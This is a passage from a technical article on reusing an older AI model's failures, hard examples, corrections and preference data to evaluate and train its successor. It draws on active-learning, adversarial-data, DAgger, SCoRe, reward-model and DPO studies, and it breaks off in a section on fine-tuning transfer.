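A new model can look worse than it is if the developer has already fixed some of the previous model's failures. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026, and its score on simulated self-harm conversations rose from 0.852 to 0.967. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on the same test, a statistically significant fall. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in live experiments, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The June update may have improved responses to the kinds of conversation in the test more than it improved behaviour in general. The live experiments could also have been too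 small to detect a rare failure.

### Counting the flagged error separately

OpenAI's test built from user-flagged errors partly corrects for the selection effect by counting answers with any error separately from answers that repeat the flagged one. The effect is strongest in the count of repeats, because each conversation was chosen for its flagged error. Other errors in the new model's answer played no direct part in that choice. If a model makes some error in 30 conversations out of 100 and repeats the flagged one in 5, a test that checked only for the flagged error would pass the other 25 faulty answers, which contain only errors that no user had flagged.

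OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often. This pattern could result from deliberate fixes or from the new model simply making different mistakes. In either case, the drop in repeated errors makes the model look more accurate than it is.

GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors of any kind than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI reported the same two improvements for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna over their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The gains were largest when the models did very little reasoning before answering. OpenAI shows these results in charts but gives no percentages in the text, so it is hard to tell how much the two improvements differ.

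OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but this is probably not the test whose percentages are missing. The figures appear under alignment, and their ratio matches the post's statement that Astra was three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test set-up. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to her that the system card did not even give the benchmark's number of test items.

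Counting every error does not fully remove the selection effect. The conversations still cover only subjects on which earlier models went wrong, so errors on new subjects cannot appear. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so plausible-sounding mistakes are probably underrepresented. The count also depends on the grader. When OpenAI had people check the grader it used for GPT-5's factual accuracy, they agreed with it on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, the grader had usually caught real errors that the people missed.

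### What old failures are still good for

The best use of a failure set is to test a fix on the model that produced the failures. Suppose a developer makes a single change that halves the failure probability on every prompt in the worked example. Failures in real use fall from 0.6% to 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 7,800 randomly chosen prompts for each version of the model. On the failure set, the rate falls from 42% to 21%, and about 75 prompts are enough.

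The successor that shared half the old model's hard prompts and was no better in real use also had a failure rate of 21%. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs to know not only the score but also whether the same prompts are hard for both versions. It is reasonable to assume they are after a small fix, but not after a new training run.

A fall in the score deserves more attention than a rise, because choosing prompts that an earlier model failed usually favours its successor. On the gore category of Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.800, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored 0.600 or less. OpenAI said gore was the only category where the new family did not perform similarly to earlier models. A fall can still mislead if the developer has recently repaired the predecessor, as the self-harm result shows.

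In principle, a developer can also correct for the selection by giving each stored prompt a weight of $1/p$, which cancels its extra chance of entering the set:

$$E[q] = E[p] \times \text{average of } \frac{q}{p} \text{ over the set}$$

The developer would have to run the old model many times on every prompt to estimate $p$. In the example, weighting would make each easy prompt count 500 times as much as a hard one, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the 165 easy prompts that entered the set by chance. Weighting also cannot recover prompts on which the old model never fails, because they never enter the set. To find the new model's failures on those prompts, the developer needs a sample of ordinary traffic.

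## Training on examples that an older model got wrong

Unlike a fair test, training data doesn't have to resemble ordinary traffic. A model learns little from examples it already handles, so developers often collect inputs that an older model got wrong or was unsure about, have people label them correctly, and train the next model on them. The labels are correct for any model, and the older model affects only which inputs are included. When people instead correct an older model's answer, the result also keeps some of that model's wording.

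### How the older model shapes the set

The classic version of this procedure is *active learning*. A developer has people label a small random part of a large pool of unlabelled text, then trains a model on that part. The model predicts labels for the rest. People label the examples where its predictions were least confident, the developer retrains the model on the larger set, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. In a second procedure, people write questions for the model, see its answers immediately, and usually earn a bonus for each question that the model gets wrong but other people can answer.

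Both procedures leave gaps. Active learning tends to miss inputs on which the model is confidently wrong, because the model shows no uncertainty about them. Writers can find confident mistakes, but they have no reason to keep asking about things the model handles well. If the next model is weak in those areas, the set will not help it.

As before, let $p$ be the older model's probability of failing on an input. Let $v$ be how much the newer model improves when it trains on that input. If a developer picks inputs in proportion to $p$, the average value of a chosen example is

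$$\frac{E[pv]}{E[p]} = E[v] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p, v)}{E[p]}$$

The first term on the right is the average value of a random example. The chosen examples are better than random ones only if the covariance is positive, meaning that the newer model tends to learn more from inputs that the older one found hard. The formula is a simplification because it treats each example's value as fixed, when in fact a model learns little more from a hundred near-identical examples than from one.

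### Tests on small models, 2018 to 2023

*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) examines what happens when a developer uses one model to choose training examples for a different one, called the successor. The models were text classifiers. One was a support vector machine, which is a classical statistical method, and the other two were small neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. They sorted movie reviews and customer reviews into positive and negative, told opinion from fact, and sorted questions by subject. The selection rules favoured examples on which the model choosing them was uncertain, on which ten versions of it disagreed, or on which its answer changed when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

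In the paper's full results, examples chosen by one model and used to train another beat an equally large random sample in only 37.5% of cases (48 of 128 comparisons, with 75 losses and 5 ties). Many of the differences were smaller than one percentage point, but the worst transfer lowered a CNN's accuracy from 74.1% to 65.2%, while the best raised it only from 76.1% to 78.0%. The change of model was only part of the problem, since examples that a model chose for itself beat random ones in just 60.9% of cases.

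The results depended heavily on the task. Lowell and colleagues also trained models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text, and on that task the chosen data beat random data in 15 of 16 transfers and tied in the other. This may be because sentences full of unfamiliar names are useful to almost any model.

Results were better five years later, when Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested 72 transfers, in which one model trained on examples another had chosen. Their paper, *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models pretrained on large amounts of text. Each run added 50 labels at a time, up to 1,500. Over the whole run, the chosen data did better than random data in 40 transfers and worse in 17, with no clear difference in 15. Leaving out the first 500 labels, the chosen data did better in 56 transfers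 and worse in only 5. They concluded that such transfer is generally reasonable. Changing models still reduced the benefit, since models that chose their own examples beat random data in 33 of 36 cases over the same later stretch.

To explain the differences, they measured how far two models disagree about what to label next. Suppose that at step $t$ the older model selects examples $a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,n}$, and the newer model would have selected $b_{t,1}, \dots, b_{t,n}$. Their *acquisition sequence mismatch* pairs the two batches as closely as possible and averages the remaining distances:

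$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n}\,\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(a_{t,i},\, b_{t,\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of pairing the examples, and $d$ is the distance between two texts based on the average meaning of their words. Transfer tended to be better when the mismatch was low on all four datasets, but the correlations were weak, between −0.11 and −0.38. The mismatch depended more on the selection rule than on the pair of models. Selecting only for uncertainty caused 11 of the 17 bad transfers, while also requiring variety within each batch caused 2. A developer cannot calculate the mismatch in advance, because it depends on which examples would have been selected using the newer model, but can still require variety within each batch.

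Similarity between the models also helps. In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) chose examples with DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT. BERT learned as well from these examples as from ones it had chosen itself, but ELECTRA did worse with them than with its own choices. This gap largely disappeared when the researchers had BERT label the rest of the pool, removed the examples whose labels were most likely to be wrong, and added the remainder to ELECTRA's training data. This restored the ordinary examples that the selection had left out.

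### Questions written to fool a model

The most encouraging result comes from reading comprehension. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had people write questions about short passages and kept only those that a model answered wrongly. They collected one set of questions using BiDAF, a model from 2017, and one each using the stronger BERT and RoBERTa. They then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each set. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much its answers overlap with the correct ones.

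| RoBERTa's training questions | Score on questions that had beaten RoBERTa | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 | 82.8 |
| Had beaten BiDAF | 39.9 | 80.0 |
| Had beaten BERT | 38.8 | 75.1 |
| Had beaten RoBERTa | 41.0 | 72.1 |

Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions that the much weaker BiDAF had got wrong and, separately, on questions that RoBERTa itself had got wrong. When tested on questions that had defeated RoBERTa, the version trained on BiDAF's failures scored only 1.1 points lower, a difference within the variation between training runs. It also lost less accuracy on ordinary questions. When the full set of ordinary training questions was added, that loss disappeared for both versions, but the gap on the harder test widened, with scores of 45.9 after training on RoBERTa's failures and 42.4 after training on BiDAF's.

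A model has to be capable enough to learn from the examples. After training on ordinary questions, BiDAF scored 15.7 on the kind of question it had previously got wrong, but it scored only 11.6 after training on questions of that kind.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the process in rounds, with much less encouraging results. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Writers first wrote examples to fool BERT, then a RoBERTa model trained on the first round's data, then one trained on data from the first two rounds. Before training on any of these examples, BERT got 28.8% of the third round's test questions right. Training on the first round raised this to 29.3%, and adding the second raised it to 33.4%, about the same as guessing. BERT reached 46.1% only after training on data from the third round.

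These findings can be reconciled. All of the models attacked in *Beat the AI* had trained only on ordinary questions, so RoBERTa could still learn something new from BiDAF's failures. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the model under attack had already learned from the earlier failures, and the writers were looking for failures that this training had not fixed. The kinds of failure also changed. Questions about numbers and quantities made up 38% of the first round's failures but 10% of the third's, according to the paper's table (its text gives 17%). The third round also introduced news, fiction and other new kinds of text, which probably made the older data less useful.

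Many rounds can still produce a useful training set. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on the same kind of task, using ten passages. One group of writers worked without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. On a test written by experts, the first group's data was best for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa made 26% fewer errors when trained on the third group's data than on the first group's.

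Wallace and colleagues then trained ALBERT, a newer model that no writer had attacked, on each of the three sets. It reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed model's failures and 85.8% with the retrained model's failures. The last score represents 16% fewer errors than with ordinary data, a smaller benefit than RoBERTa got. On two existing test sets with other passages, the kind of training data made little difference to RoBERTa.

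### The cost on other kinds of question

A larger experiment suggests that choosing training examples because a model got them wrong can hurt performance outside the original task. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) gave writers the same passages and randomly assigned them either to fool a model or just to write questions, which rules out differences between the writers as an explanation. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that were exactly correct after training on equal numbers of questions from writers with no model, from writers trying to fool BERT, and from the subset of questions that did fool BERT.

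| Test | Ordinary questions | All attempts to fool BERT | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that had beaten RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |

As in *Beat the AI*, training RoBERTa on questions that BERT got wrong helped it answer questions that had previously fooled RoBERTa. But training on ordinary questions gave better results on 11 of 12 outside test sets. The exception was DROP, whose questions were also written to fool a model. On all 12 sets, a random sample of all the attempts to fool BERT was better training data than the successful attempts alone. Trying to write hard questions therefore seems to have been useful, but discarding the ones BERT could answer was harmful.

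The writers' choice of subjects helps explain the loss. Among 1,130 questions that BERT got wrong, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 among the same number of ordinary questions. BERT was probably good at answering questions about dates and people, so the writers moved on to other subjects.

Adding the original training questions gave only limited protection. On a test of the same kind as those questions, RoBERTa then scored about the same whether it was trained on BERT's failures (72.6%) or on new ordinary questions (73.0%). On TriviaQA, training on BERT's failures still gave a lower score, 38.8% against 48.0%. Ordinary examples seem to protect performance mainly on the kind of task they come from, so a developer would need some for every task the model should keep doing well.

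### Reinforcement learning on problems the old model failed

All of these experiments used models far weaker than today's. The closest recent equivalent is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves. If it succeeds with probability $s$, the probability that $n$ attempts include both successes and failures is

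$$1 - s^n - (1-s)^n$$

Suppose that a developer allows eight attempts and has three problems on file:

| Old model's success rate | New model's success rate | Chance of a mixed result, old model | Chance of a mixed result, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 57% | 8% |
| 10% | 30% | 57% | 94% |
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 94% |

A developer who kept the problems that were useful for training the old model would keep the first, which the new model has nearly mastered, and discard the third, which would now be among the most useful. So even a perfect record of which problems were difficult for the old model would be a poor guide after a large jump in ability.

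Training on hard problems is useful when the model being trained is also the one used to choose them. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on the 10% of examples that those models had failed most often and found gains of up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% from easy examples. But *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training on problems a model never solves did little for its accuracy on a single attempt, though it could solve more of them at least once in 128 attempts. With prolonged training, the model also began to forget easy problems.

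Training mostly on hard problems can have side effects elsewhere, much as it did for Kaushik and colleagues. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model scored about six points higher on two mathematics competitions after training on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a full mix. But this training also risked lowering its scores on easier tasks in other subjects.

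It is still unclear how much a problem's usefulness for training depends on the model. *CircuitLens* (2026) ranked problems by how strongly they engaged a model's internal reasoning circuits. Low-ranked problems were better for training a 7-billion-parameter model, while high-ranked ones were better for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. The ranking had little to do with difficulty, so this is only indirect evidence about old failures. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), the difficulty rankings of prompts from two grading models largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This suggests that some difficulty comes from the prompt itself, although the comparison changed the grader, not the model being trained.

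The most direct test would be to choose problems with one generation of language model, train the next generation on them, and compare the result with training on randomly selected problems. None of these experiments included that comparison, which Lowell and colleagues made for small classifiers.

### Choosing again for the new model

A developer can keep the old labels and repeat the selection of examples with the new model. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) describes a two-step way to do this that takes little compute. A model of similar or slightly lower ability first screens out the easy problems. The model in training then attempts the rest, and the developer keeps those it solves some of the time. For safety training, *SAVeR²* (2026) likewise repeats the selection for each model, keeping moderately difficult examples and discarding those the model already handles.

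The new selection probably doesn't have to be very precise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared a selection rule that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal with one that removed 27.6%. The resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, though the experiment was too small to rule out differences of that size.

Wrong labels are a more serious concern, because they make up a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 1% of the examples in a pool have wrong labels, and an older model disagrees with all of those labels and fails on 5% of the correctly labeled examples. The wrong labels then make up 17% of its apparent failures. If it fails on only 1% of the correctly labeled examples, they make up half. *Beat the AI* shows a milder version of this trend. Other people could answer 88% of the questions written to fool BiDAF but only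 83% of those written to fool RoBERTa, the stronger model. For *P1-VL* (2026), a project on physics problems with pictures, the developers had a model attempt each problem 72 times. They treated the problems it never solved as either very hard or malformed, and used a stronger model to check and repair them.

Old failures are therefore most likely to help a new model that resembles the old one, still gets many of them wrong, and has not already trained on similar examples. A developer can check whether the new model still gets them wrong by having it attempt each example a few times. The same check can find useful problems among those the old model always or never solved, but only if the developer has kept them.

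## Training on corrections to an older model's answers

A hard question stays useful as long as a new model gets it wrong, whatever wrong answer it gives. A correction is more specific because it responds to one answer the older model gave. The new model may never give that answer, and the correction doesn't address the answers it gives instead.

Suppose a new model answers a question correctly 69% of the time, repeats the older model's mistake 1% of the time, and makes a new mistake the other 30%. If training removes the old mistake and leaves the other two answers in the same proportion, accuracy rises from 69% to 69.7%. Removing the new mistake instead would raise it to 98.6%. The correction can still help because the new model can learn to imitate the better answer it contains, but training against the old mistake adds little.

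Researchers call training data *on-policy* if the model in training produced it, and *off-policy* if another model did. The "policy" is the model's way of choosing what to do next. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts outputs from a recent saved copy of the model as on-policy. A predecessor's outputs are off-policy for its successor.

### How errors compound

The theory behind this distinction comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers tasks of $T$ steps, such as steering a kart in a racing game. Suppose that in situations the expert gets into, the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$. A mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never got into. Its training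 did not cover that situation, so it may go wrong at every remaining step.

A mistake at the first step can therefore spoil up to $T$ steps, a mistake at the second up to $T-1$, and so on. Adding these up gives a total that grows with the square of $T$. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost, the bound is

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The result changes if $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into itself:

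$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If an expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one wrong choice ruins the rest of the task even for an expert, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

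Ross and colleagues cite a case in which the growth really is quadratic at first. A learner trains to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous answer. The expected number of wrong answers is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

Each term in the sum is the chance that answer number $t$ is wrong. The formula fits a task in which one error makes every later answer wrong until another error happens to cancel it. With an error rate of 0.1%, it gives these results:

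| Steps | Wrong answers if the error rate is 0.1% on correct histories | Wrong answers if it is 0.1% on the learner's own histories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 284 | 1 |

In the middle column, wrong answers are 87 times as common at 100 steps as at 10, compared with 10 times as common in the right-hand column. Growth slows by 1,000 steps because, on average, at most half the answers in this task can be wrong.

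To get the slower growth, Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger* (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's own attempts. It then tries the task itself, and the expert marks the right choice in every situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the resulting learners falls short of the expert by an amount that grows as $uT$ times the error rate that the best single policy could achieve on all the situations visited.

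When a developer trains a new model on corrections to an old model's answers, the expert is whoever wrote the corrections, and the situations are the ones the old model got into. The reasoning behind Ross and colleagues' bounds also applies here, since the new model again trains on situations other than its own, though they did not prove the bounds for this case. If the reasoning is right, old corrections should lose the most value on long tasks, where each of a model's many steps depends on the ones before.

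Some learners can avoid this quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners that train with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models, and use the same parameters at every step. If such a learner can represent the expert's behaviour, and the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to $T$, even when the learner sees only the expert's own attempts. Without further assumptions, consulting the expert along the way cannot improve on this. If the expert's choices vary at random, the growth can still be quadratic.

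This result offers limited reassurance about old corrections, because it requires complete attempts by the expert, not a predecessor's attempts with corrections attached. Foster and colleagues also think that learning from fixed demonstrations is probably less stable in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

### Recorded mistakes and fresh ones

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran into the problem even with very recent mistakes. They wanted Gemini models to improve their own answers on a second attempt, with no hint about whether the first was wrong. They started with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. To make the examples, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition problems from the MATH dataset and paired its wrong answers with correct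 ones.

Before this training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Afterwards, it rose slightly between attempts, from 52.4% to 54.2%. Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 3.6% of problems, down from 15.8%, while the share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%.

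To find out why, Kumar and colleagues tested throughout training how well the model corrected the original model's first attempts and its own. Its corrections of the original model's attempts got better, even slightly on problems outside the training set, but its corrections of its own attempts got substantially worse. The two models differed only by this one round of training, yet the original model's mistakes were already a poor guide to the new ones.

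Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in programming. In one test, Gemini 1.0 Pro had to repair faulty programs written by an older Google model, PaLM 2. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, it wrote its own programs and then revised them. The last row of the table shows their method, SCoRe.

| Training of Gemini 1.0 Pro | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Own accuracy, first → second attempt |
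|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% → 56.7% |
| Supervised, on recorded mistakes | 59.8% | 56.1% → 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% → 64.6% |

A developer who looked only at repairs to PaLM 2's programs would have judged the two kinds of training almost equal. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the supervised model's decline is a net loss of three problems, while SCoRe's improvement is a net gain of 20.

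SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, and the model writes both attempts itself. Fresh mistakes alone were not enough, though. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to give its best answer first and then barely change it. Kumar and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In stage one, they reward only the second attempt and hold the first close to what the original model would write. In stage two, they reward both attempts and add a bonus to the second:

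$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, and changing a correct answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of the same size. On MATH, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Leaving out either stage one or the bonus roughly halved this gain, so stale mistakes were only part of the problem with the supervised training.

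In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained a model to correct the original model's first attempts as well as its own. Adding the older attempts could help substantially when training problems were scarce. The original model supplied only first attempts, and the model in training wrote new corrections each time.

### Taking over partway through a task

Later work on software agents tested the idea on much longer tasks. These models fix bugs by reading files, editing code and running tests, often over dozens of turns. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) measured how far two student models strayed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert whose attempts they had been trained to imitate. The gap between the students' histories and the expert's narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30, then kept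 growing.

To address this, they let the student start a task and had the expert take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept only the attempts that solved the problem, and trained the student on the expert's part. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Before this training, the larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2% of them. Training on 3,000 attempts by the expert alone raised this to 36.0%, while training on 2,000 of those plus 961 shared attempts raised it to 40.0%.

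The source of the corrections mattered as much as the source of the situations. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the larger student on its own part of the shared attempts, it solved only 31.8%, hardly better than before. Training it only on its own successful attempts made it much worse. On-policy data seems to help by putting the learner in its own situations, but the answers should come from a more capable source. In early experiments, a mixture of shared and expert-only attempts worked better than either alone, which is a reason to keep older demonstrations.

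*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the original method more closely. At each turn, either the student model or a stronger teacher model is randomly chosen to act, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. Whichever model acts, the student learns from what the teacher would have done. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that two small students solved, excluding 34 that the researchers could not run.

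| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Teacher's attempts only | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student's attempts only, with the teacher rating each step | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. When the student trained on the teacher's attempts, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 on their scale, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed close to 0.10. Training only on the student's attempts worked poorly at first, probably because a weak student often gets stuck early and the teacher can then only comment on a situation the student can't recover from. After about 3,000 training examples, the student trained this way solved 13% of a 100-problem sample, compared with 20% for DAgger.

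In both studies, the off-policy data came from a much stronger model. An older model is probably a closer match to its successor, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. Corrections to the older model's answers may therefore lose less value than these results suggest.

### Reward models that go stale

Developers also store corrections in a *reward model*, a separate model trained on people's comparisons of answers. It gives any answer a score, and these scores guide reinforcement learning.

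A reward model is most accurate on the kind of answers it learned from, but the model being trained gradually produces answers unlike these. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why collecting more comparisons between answers of the old kind cannot solve this problem. If a reward model is too simple to match people's judgements exactly, the version that best fits the old answers generally differs from the version that best fits the new ones, even with unlimited comparisons.

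According to *Llama 2*, Meta dealt with this in 2023 by collecting new comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from the latest versions of the model. It ended up with more than 1.4 million. Meta also built its reward models from saved copies of the chat model, so that both would contain the same information. Otherwise, the reward model might have given made-up answers higher scores. Meta kept public comparison datasets in the training data as well, because it saw no sign that they did harm.

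Meta trained the third version of the chat model only on the second version's best answers, which made it worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. From then on, Meta included the best answers from all earlier versions. It reported that this solved the problem but gave no figures. DAgger also keeps its old data and adds to it each round.

Another option is to keep adjusting the reward model during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a way to adapt it to the current model's answers while using the old comparisons. Compared with a fixed reward model, this sped up training and gave better results on a separate test set.

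Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) showed more clearly in *RewardBench 2* how closely a reward model has to match the model it trains. They used 17 reward models to train the same chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Well-matched reward models raised that score to around 60, even if their own benchmark scores were mediocre. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, including some with top benchmark scores, improved it much less. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so even closely related models can be a poor match. Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the chat model.

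The match seems to matter less when a reward model only chooses among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and the benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). For reinforcement learning, they advise developers to "take the recipe" for a good reward model and apply it to their own set-up, rather than use the finished model. A developer with a new model could therefore keep the old comparisons and use them to build a new reward model from the new model. Malik and colleagues did not test how old the comparisons can be before this stops working.

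### When another model's answers work well

Developers can also do without a reward model. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the model's current probability of giving a particular answer, and $\pi_0$ is its probability before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

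A developer can apply this formula to any pair of answers, whoever wrote them, so stored pairs are convenient to reuse. But the formula depends only on ratios of probabilities. If the new model would give the rejected answer once in a billion times, training can reduce the loss by lowering that to once in a trillion, a change users would never notice.

In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), every training method did better with on-policy pairs than with off-policy ones. Other experiments have given mixed results, which depend heavily on the starting model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues trained three models on pairs from a public dataset and on pairs of the models' own answers. The same judge ranked both kinds of pair, so they differed in their answers rather than in how they were ranked. The table shows how often each model's responses beat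 a set of reference responses, adjusted for length.

| Model | Before training | Public pairs | Own pairs | Public pairs, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on the public pairs, and it reached 44.5% after two rounds on its own answers. Zephyr gained more from the public pairs in the first round. After that round, it reached 33.3% with a round on its own answers, but only 23.8% with a second round on the public pairs. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse when it started with its own answers.

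Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model at an early stage needs varied examples, and its own answers do not provide enough variety. A model at a later stage benefits more from high-quality answers close to what it would write itself. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a similar pattern. Mistral-Base, which had not learned to follow instructions, did better when trained on a much stronger model's answers than on its own. Versions of Llama-3 and Gemma-2 that had learned to follow instructions did better with their own answers.

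A successor that starts from a new base model also goes through an early stage, so corrections to older models' answers may be most useful near the start of its post-training, before the developer switches to correcting the successor's own answers.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks where an answer is clearly right or wrong, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. If this holds across model generations, corrections to an older model's style should stay useful longer than corrections to its reasoning.

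A model can improve by training on pairs of answers from weaker models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs in which both answers came from weak models but one was better than the other. When the preferred answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model, Tülu scored 0.4 points higher on average than when trained on Tülu 3's original data, whose preferred answers were much better. Preferred answers from another small model raised Tülu's score on school mathematics by 5.5 points, although that model was worse at the subject than Tülu. Tülu apparently learned what made one answer better than the other and could apply this to produce answers better than both. An old model's bad answer and a modest improvement on it might therefore still be useful for training a stronger successor.

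None of these experiments compared pairs from an older model with pairs from its successor. They mostly measured general quality, so they are weak evidence about whether old pairs would stop a particular failure. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise that a developer who is unsure can use. The new model generates one batch of answers before training, a judge compares them, and the developer mixes the resulting pairs with the old ones. This takes much less work than judging new answers throughout training.

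### Reusing the fix itself

A developer can also keep the effect of the old training instead of the data. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and fine-tuning changes them. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, calculated this change for one version of a model and added it to the next:

$$\text{new tuned model} \approx \text{new base model} + (\text{old tuned model} - \text{old base model})$$

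The calculation takes almost no computing time, but the two versions need matching sets of weights, so it does not work directly when the new model has a different size or design.

Lin and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The table shows accuracy in percent.

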